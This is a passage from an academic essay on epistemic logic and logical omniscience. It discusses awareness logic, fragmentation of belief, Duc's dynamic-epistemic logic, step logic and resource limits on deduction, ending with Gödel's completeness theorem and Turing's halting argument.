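Three applications of modus ponens now yield r. Many textbooks set up all of classical propositional logic this way, with modus ponens as the only rule and everything else in the axioms. The new premise is a logical truth, so it adds nothing to the reasoner's implicit knowledge. But the reasoner could not have deduced it with modus ponens, which produces nothing from the original three sentences. The conditional has to come from a teacher or from another method the reasoner already has, such as checking truth tables.

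The trick also relies on modus ponens already being available. Lewis Carroll showed what happens without it in his dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles and the Tortoise discuss an argument from Euclid, whose premises and conclusion are roughly these:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
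- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not accept Z. Achilles asks him to accept C as well, "if A and B are true, then Z is true". The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C in his notebook, but the Tortoise still does not accept Z. He points out that they need D, "if A, B and C are true, then Z is true", and he is happy to grant that too. Some months later, Achilles is still writing, and the notebook looks nearly full.

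In Konolige's terms, the Tortoise's base set grows in every round, but his set of rules stays empty. With no rules, R(E) = E whatever E contains, so Z never appears unless the Tortoise simply accepts it. Z was in Cn(E) from the start, and adding the conditionals doesn't change Cn(E) because they are all logical truths. A reasoner who could apply modus ponens would need at most C to derive Z. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle later used the story to argue that knowing how to infer is different from knowing one more truth. Konolige's model supports his argument, since adding to the base set never changes the set of rules.

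Reasoning can build new rules out of old ones, as the waiter did on his way to the table. But anything a reasoner can derive with the new rule, it could already derive with the old ones, so R(E) does not grow, and reasoning alone cannot supply a consequence that R(E) lacks. People can also acquire rules through training. A student who has worked through enough proofs by cases begins to produce them herself, even if she has never heard the rule stated, but she does not deduce this ability from anything she held before.

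### Missing concepts

A reasoner can infer "p or q" from p for any sentence q that it can formulate. William III could not have formulated a sentence about nuclear war, so he could not have inferred one this way, however good his logic was.

Fagin and Halpern's awareness logic represents this limit by giving an agent, at each world, a set of sentences that she is aware of. Write Aφ for "the agent is aware of φ". Explicit knowledge is then implicit knowledge plus awareness:

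Exφ ↔ (Kφ ∧ Aφ)

Fagin and colleagues imagine asking someone in the early 1990s who did not follow computing whether he knew that the price of SIMMs, a kind of memory module, was going down. The question would puzzle him, and it would be odd to say either that he knew or that he didn't.

The logic leaves open what awareness is. An agent's awareness set can be any set of sentences, and Aφ might mean that she is familiar with the ideas in φ, or that she can compute whether φ is true within a certain time. On the computational reading, a program might be aware of "φ or ψ" but not of "ψ or φ", because it checks the left side first and gets stuck on ψ. Fagin and colleagues illustrate the effect of order with the product 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 × 9 × 0, which takes less work to compute starting from the 0. But if being aware of a theorem just means being able to work it out in the time available,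 saying that someone was not aware of it does not explain her ignorance.

The conceptual reading is more informative. Suppose the agent is aware of a sentence exactly when she is aware of every atomic sentence in it. If she explicitly knows φ and φ → ψ, then she implicitly knows ψ by the K axiom. She is also aware of ψ, because it is part of φ → ψ, so she explicitly knows ψ. She therefore explicitly knows whatever follows by modus ponens from what she explicitly knows, and she also knows every tautology she can formulate. In an invented dinner conversation in *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (Belardinelli and Schipper, 2024), an economist tells a computer scientist that this kind of unawareness is bounded perception, not bounded rationality, because the agent reasons perfectly about everything she is aware of.

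Reasoning can supply a missing concept if the reasoner can define it in terms she already has. Someone who understands whole numbers and multiplication can define prime numbers without help and then prove things about them. If no such definition is possible, deduction cannot supply the concept, because its rules only rearrange and combine the reasoner's existing vocabulary. In Song (2022), the agent's belief base determines her awareness, which is not a separate component of the model. If a concept is available only when it occurs in a sentence of the base, deduction confined to the base's vocabulary cannot add a new one.

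A reasoner may still be able to work out that she is missing something. Halpern and Rêgo (2006), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, observe that the standard propositional logics of awareness cannot express this, because in them an agent can know that there are facts she is unaware of only if there is a particular fact that she knows she is unaware of. They add quantifiers, so that the agent can know there is some such fact without being able to say which. William might well have believed, reasonably, that future wars would involve weapons he could not conceive of, but he could not have deduced the concept of nuclear war from that belief.

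When an agent acquires a concept from outside, her other knowledge may change too. The economist in Belardinelli and Schipper's dialogue asks why an agent who becomes aware of something should then know explicitly exactly what she previously knew implicitly. The question is fair, because anyone who explained nuclear war to William would have to tell him something about nuclear weapons, and this would rule out some of the worlds he considers possible as well as add to his vocabulary. The computer scientist replies that one can compare two states of mind that differ only in awareness, much as economists vary one factor and hold the others fixed. The economist answers that Fagin and Halpern's models do not always contain such a pair. One can't settle the matter by questioning the agent, because a question about nuclear war makes her aware of it.

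### Aware of the conclusion but unsure of it

Defining explicit knowledge as implicit knowledge plus awareness is problematic even when no concept is missing. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, from December 2025, gives the example of a geometry exam. Two students look at a diagram and have to say whether angle x is 30 degrees. The proof uses three facts that both have learned, including the exterior angle theorem, which says that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two interior angles not next to it. Student a has all three facts in mind. Student b isn't thinking of the exterior angle theorem, so she does not derive the intermediate result that two angles in the diagram add up to 60 degrees, and she cannot complete the proof.

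Both students implicitly know that x is 30 degrees, since it follows from what they have learned and what they can see. Both are also aware of the sentence "angle x is 30 degrees", because the exam question contains it. The equation therefore implies that both explicitly know the answer, but b plainly does not.

The proposed repair makes b's unawareness enlarge the range of worlds she has to consider. If two worlds differ only in sentences she is unaware of, she cannot tell them apart. Call the intermediate result m and the answer x. The model has three worlds:

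- In the actual world w, both m and x are true.
- In world v, m is false and x is true.
- In world u, x is false.

At w, both students' information rules out v and u. It does not distinguish v from u, because the proof of x is unavailable where m is false. Student b is unaware of m, so w and v look the same to her, and from v she cannot rule out u. To know a sentence explicitly, she needs it to be true at every world she can reach through a chain of such links. The chain from w to v to u ends in a world where x is false, so b does not explicitly know x. Student a is aware of m and can tell w from v, so she has no link from w to v and cannot reach u by this chain.

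In this logic, explicit knowledge of a sentence implies both implicit knowledge of it and awareness of it, but an agent can have both and still lack explicit knowledge. If the agent is aware of every atomic sentence, its explicit and implicit knowledge coincide, as they do in Fagin and Halpern's logic.

Student b is in a better position than William. She has the concepts of angle, sum and degree, so she can formulate m, and she has learned the theorem that leads to it. She might recall the theorem if she thought a little longer, or prove it again from the fact that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, and neither would require new information. But the paper sets aside the case of a chess player who knows the rules and does not see that she can force checkmate. A student could likewise have every step of the geometry proof in mind and not yet have put the steps together, and the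 logic would still credit her with the answer.

In *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, Giordani presses an objection to van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada's definition of explicit knowledge, one they had acknowledged themselves. A mathematician who accepts the axioms of arithmetic and wonders whether a certain sentence is a theorem must be aware of that sentence. If it is a theorem, the definition implies that she already believes it explicitly, so she would have nothing left to find out.

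His other example is Frege's Basic Law V, an axiom that Frege believed until Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 that it led to a contradiction. The logic misdescribes this case whether or not it allows Frege's range of possible worlds to be empty. A contradictory sentence is true at no possible world, so if the range must contain at least one world, Frege could never have believed the law. If the range can be empty, he could have believed it, but only by also explicitly believing every sentence he was aware of, including plain contradictions, because an empty range contains no world where a sentence could be false.

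Giordani also objects that the standard semantics does not tie implicit belief to explicit belief, since an agent can implicitly believe an atomic sentence regardless of what she explicitly believes. This is a problem only for those who, like Levesque, want implicit beliefs to be the consequences of explicit ones.

Giordani's alternative starts from explicit belief. The agent has a database of sentences that she holds true, and she implicitly believes whatever is true at every world where the whole database is true. She is aware of a sentence if she has taken some attitude to it, meaning that the database contains the sentence, its negation, or an acknowledgement that it contains neither. The mathematician who has noted that her question is open is therefore aware of the theorem and implicitly believes it, but does not yet explicitly believe it. This description of her seems right, and it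 implies that she still lacks an inference, which reasoning can supply.

### Divided information

A reasoner who has the rule, the concepts and both premises may still not draw the conclusion, because she holds the premises in separate parts of her mind. In the third logic that Fagin and Halpern proposed, an agent has several frames of mind. Each frame is the set of worlds she considers possible when she is in it, and she knows φ if φ is true in every world of at least one frame. Fagin and colleagues mention a politician who believes in a balanced budget in one frame of mind and believes that spending must rise a great deal in another. They also mention physicists who work with both quantum theory and general relativity while believing that the two may well be incompatible.

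Suppose an agent has two frames of mind. In one she has the information that p, and in the other that p → q. The sentences p and q allow four worlds.

| World | Possible in the first frame | Possible in the second frame | Possible in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q both true | yes | yes | yes |
| p true, q false | yes | no | no |
| p false, q true | no | yes | no |
| p and q both false | no | yes | no |

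Each frame leaves open a world where q is false, so she does not know q in either. If she pooled the information, only a world where q is true would remain, and she would know q. According to a review of Fagin and Halpern's *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning*, implicit belief in this logic is in a sense the result of such pooling. If an agent has a single frame of mind, the model becomes an ordinary Kripke model, and explicit and implicit knowledge coincide.

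Philosophers call this condition fragmentation. David Lewis gives a personal example in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These three beliefs cannot all be true. Lewis did not end up believing every sentence as a result, because he relied on different beliefs on different occasions and never used all three at once.

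Robert Stalnaker needed fragmentation to explain how deduction can be informative. In *Inquiry* (1984), he takes the content of a belief to be a set of possible worlds and ties belief to what a person is disposed to do. On this account, two beliefs are separate if the person can act on each but does not act as would be appropriate given both. A host may refuse to buy peanuts because Ann is allergic to all nuts, know that marzipan contains almonds, and still offer Ann marzipan. When she realises her mistake, she learns nothing new about Ann or marzipan. She puts together two pieces of information she already had, and can now act on both at once.

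Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and Information Access*, describe a fragmented mind by listing which information is available for which purpose. Many English speakers cannot name a word that ends in "mt", but they say yes at once when asked whether "dreamt" is such a word. Their knowledge of the spelling is available for checking the word but not for finding it, so one cannot simply say that they have it or lack it. They could find the word without learning anything new by going through the words they know until they came to "dreamt", though this might take hours.

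A reasoner can combine premises that she holds in different frames of mind without any new observation, but she has to actually do it, and she may not see the need. Fagin and colleagues describe "narrow-minded agents", who in each frame of mind believe that it is their only one. Such an agent reasons perfectly within each frame, so she believes that she draws every conclusion from what she knows. Yet she may hold p in one frame and p → q in another and never conclude q. She will not find the division by examining her own beliefs, because each frame seems complete while she is in it.

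### One agent as a group

How could the parts of a divided mind come together? Allo (2011), in *The Many Faces of Closure and Introspection*, treats a single reasoner as if she were a group of agents, which he calls components, and treats her deductions as communication among them. The components need not be parts of the brain. They can be states or frames of mind, and Allo does not claim that an individual's knowledge really is the knowledge of a group. He borrows the notions that logicians use for groups:

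- A group has distributed knowledge of φ if, for every world where φ is false, some member can exclude it. This corresponds to implicit knowledge.
- Someone in the group knows φ if a single member can exclude all the worlds where φ is false. This corresponds to explicit knowledge.
- Everybody knows φ if each member can do so. This corresponds to explicit knowledge that is also readily accessible, since any component could produce the answer.

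Separating the last two notions answers Stalnaker's objection that the distinction between explicit and implicit marks both what a person has stored and what she can readily use. These can differ, because a stored fact may be hard to retrieve, and an easy consequence may be available immediately without having been stored. In Allo's model, a fact that only one of many components knows is stored but hard to find.

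In the example with two frames, q is distributed knowledge. If the component that knows p sends it to the component that knows p → q, the receiver can exclude the remaining worlds where q is false, and so comes to know q. Viewed from outside, the agent has made a deduction, but this happened because one component received a message from another, and the system as a whole gained no information. The components could also send everything they know to one designated component, the "wise man", or to one another. Allo considers only whether such a procedure exists, not the resources it would require.

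Even unlimited communication may not be enough, however. Suppose a group has two components, and p is true at the actual world and false at two other worlds, which are otherwise exactly alike. The first component can exclude one of these worlds and the second can exclude the other. Together they exclude both, so p is distributed knowledge. But each component leaves open a world where p is false, and because the two worlds are exactly alike, neither can express in a sentence which one it has excluded. Pooling all the sentences they know therefore will not yield p.

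Allo regards this as a defect of certain Kripke models and considers only models without it. If implicit knowledge means the consequences of what the components can state, he is right to exclude the defective models, because p does not follow from what the components can state. If it means everything the information state supports, the example is another case of information that the available sentences cannot fully express. Sentences about what the reasoner has not yet worked out cause a separate difficulty, even in the models Allo keeps.

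Fragmentation explains failures to combine separately held premises much better than it explains other failures of deduction. Allo assumes that every component is a perfect reasoner, and in Fagin and Halpern's logic an agent likewise knows, in each frame of mind, everything that follows from what she knows in that frame. On both accounts, an agent can miss a conclusion only if it depends on at least two premises held in different places. A mathematician who had all the axioms of a theory in one frame of mind would therefore know every theorem, and everyone would recognise every tautology, since a tautology needs no premises.

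Stalnaker answers that someone ignorant of a mathematical truth does not know what proposition a certain sentence expresses. On his account there is only one necessary proposition, and everybody believes it, so the mathematician must be ignorant of a contingent fact about words and symbols. But she usually knows what the symbols mean and how the language combines them, and what the whole sentence expresses follows from that. Stalnaker must therefore say that her knowledge of the language is divided too. He may be right about a long formula whose parts she cannot survey at once. But when she fully understands a short conjecture and has tried for years to prove it, it is more natural to say that she has brought everything together and has not yet found the proof.

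## Can every consequence be reached by reasoning, given enough time?

A mathematician can have every axiom, rule and concept she needs for a proof, keep them all in mind, and still not have found the proof. Only the deductions remain, so it seems that she could reach any consequence of the axioms by reasoning for long enough. In *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents*, Ho Ngoc Duc (1997) built a logic in which one can prove a version of this claim, but the proof relies on strong assumptions about the reasoner. The claim is also easy to confuse with the stronger claim that she could at some point have drawn every consequence.

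### Omniscience or ignorance

Duc begins by noting that standard epistemic logic makes agents logically omniscient. Most attempts to avoid this weaken the logic, for instance by removing some of the agent's inference rules. But a logic weak enough to allow for any lapse no longer implies even that someone who knows "p and q" knows p. It fits a person who cannot reason at all just as well as it fits a competent one, and Duc calls this opposite problem logical ignorance. In *Logical omniscience vs. logical ignorance*, a section of his later doctoral thesis, he lists some of the agents that such logics permit, including "complete idiots", who cannot draw the simplest inference, and "ultimate fools", who believe nothing but contradictions.

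Duc doubts that anyone can say which consequences of an agent's knowledge are obvious. This makes it hard to defend the compromise that agents know the obvious consequences but may miss the rest. The length of the shortest proof is a poor guide to obviousness, since a theorem that takes two lines to prove in one proof system may take twenty in another.

Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper describe a worse problem with the compromise in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* (2019). Suppose an agent believes everything she could derive in one step from her beliefs. Take any proof that starts from those beliefs, with lines q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. She believes q₁, because it is one step away. But then q₂ is one step away from her beliefs, so she believes that too, and so on to the last line. An agent who believes every easy consequence of her beliefs therefore believes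 everything that can be proved from them, however long the proof. The argument assumes only that each single step is easy, which is hard to deny for a rule such as modus ponens.

So competence in logic can't mean already believing the easy consequences. Bjerring and Skipper treat it as an ability to infer them. Suppose someone believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining the streets are wet. Asked whether the streets are wet, she says yes at once. She need not have believed it before, because the question can prompt her to make the inference. The question gives her no new premise, so she still reaches the answer by reasoning alone.

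Duc had reached a similar conclusion in *Explicit knowledge*, the opening of the next chapter of his thesis. He argues that no logical relations hold among the sentences an agent knows at a single moment, though logicians had looked for them there, and that a rational agent is distinguished by how her knowledge can develop.

### After some course of thought

Duc's logic supplies the action that van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada's principle for explicit knowledge left blank. He writes KA for explicit knowledge of A, although Hintikka's K fits implicit knowledge better. For each inference rule R he adds an operator ⟨R⟩, where ⟨R⟩A means that A is true after some use of R. The principle for modus ponens (MP) is then:

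KA ∧ K(A → B) → ⟨MP⟩KB

Longer inferences need several actions in the right order. Someone who knows the single sentence "A, and if A then B" can come to know "A and B", but she has to split the conjunction, apply modus ponens, and then join A and B.

Often we care only whether the agent can reach a conclusion, not how. Duc therefore introduces F, which stands for a course of thought, meaning a finite sequence of one or more of the reasoning steps available to the agent. ⟨F⟩A means that A is true after some course of thought, and [F]A means that A is true after every course of thought. These operators behave like "at some future time" and "at every future time" in the logic of time, except that time passes only as the agent thinks.

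His main axioms, for a single agent, are these:

- **Modus ponens:** KA ∧ K(A → B) → ⟨F⟩KB.
- **Truth:** KA → A.
- **Persistence:** KA → [F]KA. The agent does not forget what she knows while she reasons, and it stays true. The axiom does not cover sentences such as "I do not know that q", which reasoning can make false.
- **Logical axioms:** ⟨F⟩KA, whenever A is one of three standard kinds of axiom for propositional logic. One kind has the form A → (B → A).
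- **Transitivity:** [F]A → [F][F]A. This amounts to ⟨F⟩⟨F⟩A → ⟨F⟩A, so one course of thought followed by another counts as a single course of thought.

Further axioms concern the agent's reflection on her own knowledge. Duc proves that the system is consistent by deleting every K and F, which turns each axiom into an ordinary tautology. The modus ponens axiom, for instance, becomes "if A and A → B, then B". Deleting the operators treats the agent as knowing every truth, so the axioms still permit an omniscient agent. They no longer require one, because according to Duc neither KA ∧ K(A → B) → KB nor even K(A ∧ B) → KA is a theorem.

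His central result takes the place of omniscience. For sentences A and B that don't mention knowledge:

If A → B is provable in propositional logic, then KA → ⟨F⟩KB is a theorem.

To see how the axioms work together, let A be p and B be q → p. B follows from A because a conditional is true whenever its second part is true.

1. Kp. This is an assumption.
2. ⟨F⟩K(p → (q → p)). The sentence that she comes to know is a logical axiom.
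3. [F]Kp. This follows from line 1 by persistence.
4. ⟨F⟩(Kp ∧ K(p → (q → p))). Some course of thought brings her to know the conditional, by line 2, and she still knows p at the end of it, by line 3.
5. ⟨F⟩⟨F⟩K(q → p). After that course of thought she can apply modus ponens.
6. ⟨F⟩K(q → p). This follows from line 5 by transitivity.

So Kp → ⟨F⟩K(q → p) is a theorem. In general, A → B need not be an axiom, so line 2 requires that the agent can come to know any provable sentence. Duc proves this by induction on the length of the proof. Suppose the last line, D, comes from C and C → D by modus ponens. Both have shorter proofs, so we may assume that she can come to know each of them. To derive D, she must know both at once. She can come to know C → D first, and by persistence she will still know it later. Since ⟨F⟩KC is a theorem, it is still true once she knows C → D, so she can then come to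 know C, and then D.

Duc also proves that an agent who knows A and knows B can come to know "A and B". This extends the result to any number of premises, because a deduction is finite, so it uses only finitely many of them. The agent can join these into one sentence and reason from that. So in propositional logic, she can reach each member of Cn(E).

### What the result requires

The agent reaches every consequence only under these conditions:

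- Her rules are complete.
- What she knows persists.
- She follows a schedule that neglects no inference for ever.
- She has no limit on time or memory.

More time may not help a reasoner whose rules are incomplete, such as the one who could not reason by cases. In Duc's system, the axioms for modus ponens and the logical axioms guarantee that the reasoner's rules are complete. Mattias Skipper Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, objects that Duc therefore cannot describe an agent who has some rules and lacks others. Duc allows variants with fewer axioms, but even in those, ⟨F⟩ would not show which rules the agent had used.

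Rasmussen's example of an incomplete reasoner is an infinitely powerful chess computer that lacks one of the rules of chess and so cannot decide whether White has a winning strategy. This seems to be a different kind of case, because the rules are premises about the game, and without one of them the answer may not follow from the computer's information at all. In *A Logic of Finite Syntactic Epistemic States*, Thomas Ågotnes (2004) gives a more convincing diagnosis for human players, which is that they know the rules perfectly well but do not have enough time to reason from them.

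Persistence matters whenever an inference uses a premise twice. In Duc's example, the agent infers B from A and A → B, and wants to conclude "A and B". If she forgot A immediately after applying modus ponens, she could not finish. A premise can also become false as the world changes. Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis (1990), in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, consider a reasoner who holds "it is now 3pm" and is still reasoning at 3:15. She has to drop the sentence, although she has forgotten nothing and made no mistake.

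The need for a schedule is less obvious because ⟨F⟩KB is easy to misread. It means that some course of thought leads the agent to know B, not that she will follow that course. Suppose she holds p and p → q, but infers "p and p", then "p and p and p", and so on forever. Each inference is valid, and ⟨F⟩Kq remains true because q is always one step away, but she never knows q.

One crude schedule would prevent this. The agent goes through all strings of symbols, shortest first, and whenever a string is a correct proof from her premises, she adds its last line to what she holds. Every proof is finite, so she eventually reaches each one, though it may take her very long. With an alphabet of only ten symbols, she has to go through more than 10⁹⁹ shorter strings before she reaches a proof of 100 symbols.

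Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis use a different schedule in their step logic. At each discrete time step, the reasoner draws every conclusion that its rules yield from what it held at the previous step, so it never postpones an available inference. In their simplest version, which covers only propositional logic, the reasoner receives finitely many axioms at a time and never holds infinitely many sentences. It still proves every tautology eventually, because each proof uses finitely many axioms and the reasoner has received all of them by some step. But the number of sentences can grow fast. If a rule joins any two sentences into a conjunction, ten sentences yield a hundred conjunctions at the next step.

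Duc's axioms also imply that the agent's reasoning has no last moment. The logical axioms guarantee that she can always come to know some tautology after a further course of thought, so one must always be available. No mortal reasoner satisfies this, since someone with time for 1,000 more inferences can reach only what she can derive in 1,000 steps. The axioms also rule out a fixed limit on the agent's memory, because she can learn any number of tautologies and, by persistence, keeps them all.

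### Each consequence and all of them

Suppose the reasoner satisfies all these conditions. Let E₀ be the finite set of sentences she starts with, and Eₙ what she holds after n steps. One can then make two claims about her, and only the claim about each consequence is true:

- **Each:** for every φ in Cn(E₀), there is an n such that φ is in Eₙ.
- **All:** there is an n such that every φ in Cn(E₀) is in Eₙ.

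The two claims differ in the order of "every" and "there is". In the claim about each consequence, n can depend on φ, so a harder theorem may take longer. The claim about all of them requires a single n late enough for every theorem. Someone who counts 1, 2, 3 and so on forever will reach each number, but she will never have counted them all. Similarly, a reasoner who adds one sentence at every step holds only finitely many at any time, so she never holds all of Cn(E₀), which is infinite.

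If she retains what she knows, she can eventually know all the consequences on any finite list at once. Suppose she infers one theorem at step 12 and another at step 4,000. She knows both from step 4,000 onwards. With a longer list, she knows every item once she has inferred the last one. An infinite list may have no last item, so there may be no step at which she knows all of it.

Courses of thought can also branch, as Duc explains in *Axioms for dynamic-epistemic logic*. An agent might work towards one consequence or another, and her resulting state depends on which she chooses. If she still has what she needs to derive the consequence she neglected, she can go back and derive it, so the two branches can lead to a state where she knows both consequences. But this principle, too, brings together only finitely many results at a time.

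Duc's theorem supports only the claim that an agent can come to know each consequence individually. KA → ⟨F⟩KB is a separate theorem for each consequence B of A. Each formula in his language mentions only finitely many sentences, so he cannot use one to state that an agent comes to know all the consequences of A. In his prose, however, he comes close to this stronger claim when he writes that an agent who reasons correctly and has enough time might reach an ideal state in which she has drawn all the consequences of her beliefs. He then concedes, "This ideal state can never be achieved by real agents".

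The concession should go further. By Duc's own definition, a course of thought has finitely many steps. If the agent starts with finitely many sentences and each step adds one more, no course of thought leads to the ideal state, even for an immortal agent with unlimited room for memory to grow, because reaching it would take infinitely many steps. *Explicit knowledge and reasoning actions*, another section of Duc's thesis, states more carefully that an agent may know all logical truths in principle but "never knows them all at once explicitly". Ågotnes likewise holds that agents must in principle be able to find any consequence, given enough time, and that what an agent holds at any moment is finite. These two views would conflict if "any consequence" meant all of them together.

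Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call the set of everything a reasoner ever infers the "final tray of conclusions", into which theorems drop one by one. For the reasoner described above, the final tray is Cn(E₀), so it is a fixed point. But it is the union of E₀, E₁, E₂ and all the later sets, not any one of them, so the reasoner approaches it but never holds all of it at once. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis complain that logicians have mostly studied whether a sentence is in the tray and have ignored when it got there.

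### Three memory slots

Suppose a reasoner has only three memory slots that can each hold one sentence. They contain p, p → q and q → r. She sees that q follows, but she can write it down only by overwriting one of these sentences.

| What she does | Slots afterwards | Do the three original sentences still follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | p, p → q, q → r | Yes |
| Writes q over p → q | p, q, q → r | Yes |
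| Then writes r over q → r | p, q, r | Yes |
| Instead starts by writing q over p | q, p → q, q → r | No, p does not |

If she overwrites p → q with q, she loses no information, because p → q follows from q. The same is true when she overwrites q → r with r. She ends up with p, q and r, which have the same consequences as the sentences she started with.

If she overwrites p with q, she can't recover p by reasoning. The original sentences can all be true only if p, q and r are true. The new ones can also all be true when p is false and q and r are true. Valid rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, so she can't infer p from the new sentences. She can still infer r, but she could get p back only through observation or testimony. In general, she can safely write t over s when s follows from t together with the sentences in the other slots.

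Even a safe move can leave her short of working space. Suppose her three slots hold p, q and r, and she wants p → q back, which follows from q. If she has a rule that leads directly from q to p → q, she can write p → q over q without losing anything. But if she reasons with Duc's axioms and modus ponens, she must first write down q → (p → q). Her slots are full, so she has to overwrite p, q or r, and she cannot recover the one she overwrites from what remains.

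A reasoner who can join sentences into conjunctions can get around this limit. She writes "p and q" over p, and then "p and q and r" over q. The second conjunction contains all her information, so she can use the other two slots as working space. A limit of three slots therefore restricts her little if each slot can hold a sentence of any length.

Real memories limit the number of symbols, and this is a much more serious restriction. If a memory holds at most 1,000 symbols, the reasoner can never write down a consequence of 1,001 symbols, and every set of sentences has consequences longer than that. It is then false even that each consequence can be reached given enough time. A small memory also limits how long reasoning can produce anything new. A memory of 20 binary digits has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states. If the reasoner's next step depends only on what is in its memory, it must return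 to an earlier state within that many steps and then repeat the same inferences forever.

It therefore matters a great deal whether "finite memory" means that the reasoner holds finitely many sentences at any moment or that she can never exceed a fixed limit. Ågotnes assumes only the first, so that he can concentrate on time. He also counts sentences that an agent has written on paper or stored in a database as part of what she holds. This seems fair, since reading her own notes gives her no new premises, but she still needs a supply of paper or other storage.

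### Counting the steps

⟨F⟩ applies equally to a conclusion one step away and one a billion steps away. Duc later argued in his thesis that a theory of agents with limited resources should restrict how often the agents can apply their rules rather than which rules they have. Several logicians have since included the number of steps, or the resources they use, in the logic.

Rasmussen does this by naming every rule and giving it a cost, which one can think of as the time it takes to apply. He starts with Mary, who sees that it is raining and knows that if it is raining she should wear a rain jacket. She applies modus ponens once and reaches for the jacket. In a longer example, an agent knows "not not φ" and φ → ψ, and wants to know "φ and ψ". Rasmussen proves:

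K¬¬φ ∧ K(φ → ψ) → ⟨DN⟩⟨MP⟩⟨CI⟩K(φ ∧ ψ)

She eliminates the double negation (DN), applies modus ponens, and then introduces the conjunction (CI). In the full notation, each operator also shows how many units of resource its step uses. If the steps used 1, 2 and 1 units, the conclusion would take 4, and an agent with only 3 could not reach it this way. Duc's formula for the same case would be true of both this agent and one with enough units.

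Rasmussen's axioms need a repair, however. They say that whatever else was true before an inference remains true after it, while Duc limits this to suitable sentences. Suppose an agent knows p and p → q but does not yet know q. The axioms then imply that after applying modus ponens she both knows q and does not know it. A restriction like Duc's would remove this contradiction, and the theorem about "φ and ψ" would still hold.

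Bjerring and Skipper count steps without considering how difficult each one is. They call a consequence trivial for an agent if she can derive it in at most n applications of her rules, where n depends on her abilities. An experienced logician may see at once that "if not q, then not p" implies "not both p and not q", while a first-year student has to work it out. If n is 0, no consequence is trivial, and as n grows without limit, every consequence she can derive with her rules becomes trivial.

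On this picture, what an agent can answer depends on what she has already been asked. Suppose n is 2, and a conclusion is six steps away. She can't answer at once if someone asks about it directly. But if someone first asks about the sentence two steps along, and then about the one four steps along, the last question is as easy as the others. A good teacher can lead a student to a theorem in this way without stating any premise that the student lacks. The teacher's choice of questions replaces the schedule that the student would otherwise need.

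Most of these accounts represent knowledge as a list of sentences. Bjerring and Skipper keep the idea that an agent believes whatever is true in every world she considers possible, but they add impossible worlds, where the laws of logic can fail. Before someone has inferred that the streets are wet, she may consider a world where it is raining, where the streets are wet if it is raining, and where it is not true that the streets are wet. After the inference, she no longer considers any such world. Deduction therefore changes which worlds she considers, whereas the waiter in Velázquez-Quesada's restaurant added a sentence to his list and still considered the same worlds.

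In his later work *Small steps in dynamics of information* (2011), Velázquez-Quesada explains why a list is useful alongside the range by comparing two parts of a mathematical proof. When a mathematician writes "suppose that x is even", she narrows the range of cases. The steps that follow don't narrow it further, since the theorem is already true in every remaining case. An omniscient agent would not need those steps, but they are often what everyone else needs most from the proof.

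Anthia Solaki's *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners* (2021) combines impossible worlds with an account of the cognitive resources that reasoning uses, and it draws on experiments about human reasoning. Her agents perform each deductive step separately and can continue only as long as their resources last. She applies the same approach to distributed knowledge. The members of a group have to communicate and reason, both of which use up resources, before they know what follows from their pooled information. Allo's model of a single mind as a group leaves out resource limits, and Solaki's treatment of them would be a natural addition.

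Step logic differs from these accounts because the world can change while the reasoner is still reasoning. Drapkin and Perlis proposed it in *Step-Logics* in 1986 as a way to study what a reasoner has concluded at a given time. In the more advanced versions, the reasoner can refer to the current step, receive new observations and give up earlier conclusions. It may have no final set of consequences, a point that *Step-Logic and the Three-Wise-Men Problem* also stresses. In that puzzle, each wise man works out the colour of the spot on his own forehead partly from how long the others have stayed silent. He could not learn anything from that delay if all three drew every consequence instantly.

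Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis also see an advantage in slow deduction. A step-logic reasoner with contradictory beliefs has drawn only finitely many conclusions at any step, so it does not yet believe everything. It can notice that it holds both p and "not p", and give up one of them before it draws more conclusions from the contradiction.

In one example, Dudley must save Nell from an approaching train. Every second he spends planning leaves him one second less to carry out the plan. A perfect plan may follow from what he knows, and he might find it if he thought for long enough, but he also has to notice when it is too late to keep thinking.

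## Which consequences lie beyond computation, or beyond any affordable computation?

Duc proved his theorem for propositional logic, which treats a sentence such as "every number has a successor" as a single unit. Mathematicians usually need at least first-order logic, where "every" and "some" range over individual objects such as numbers. In second-order logic they also range over sets of objects. A reasoner with unlimited time could derive every consequence of her premises in first-order logic, but not in second-order logic. If her time is limited, she may not have enough to finish the search even in propositional logic.

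### What follows and what can be derived

Logicians use models to define what follows from a set of sentences E in these richer logics. A model of E is a collection of objects, with an interpretation of the names, predicates and function symbols, in which every sentence of E is true. A sentence φ follows from E if it is true in every model of E. φ is derivable from E if a finite number of steps, each allowed by the inference rules, leads from E to φ. Since the first definition is about truth and the second is about rules, they might not pick out the same sentences.

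In his doctoral thesis of 1929, Kurt Gödel proved the completeness theorem for first-order logic, which states that whatever follows from E can be derived from E with standard rules. E may have infinitely many models, some of them infinitely large, so nobody could inspect them all, but a derivation is a finite string that one can check line by line. A reasoner who goes through all possible derivations, shortest first, will therefore eventually find each first-order consequence of E.

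She has no general way to find out that a sentence does not follow. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no procedure correctly answers every question of the form "does φ follow from E?", even when E is finite. The now standard version of Turing's argument is about whether computer programs stop:

1. Suppose that a program H could tell, for any program, whether it would ever stop if it received its own text as input.
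2. Write a program D that runs H on its input. If H answers "it stops", D runs forever. If H answers "it never stops", D stops.
3. Give D its own text. Whichever answer H gives about D is wrong, so H cannot exist.

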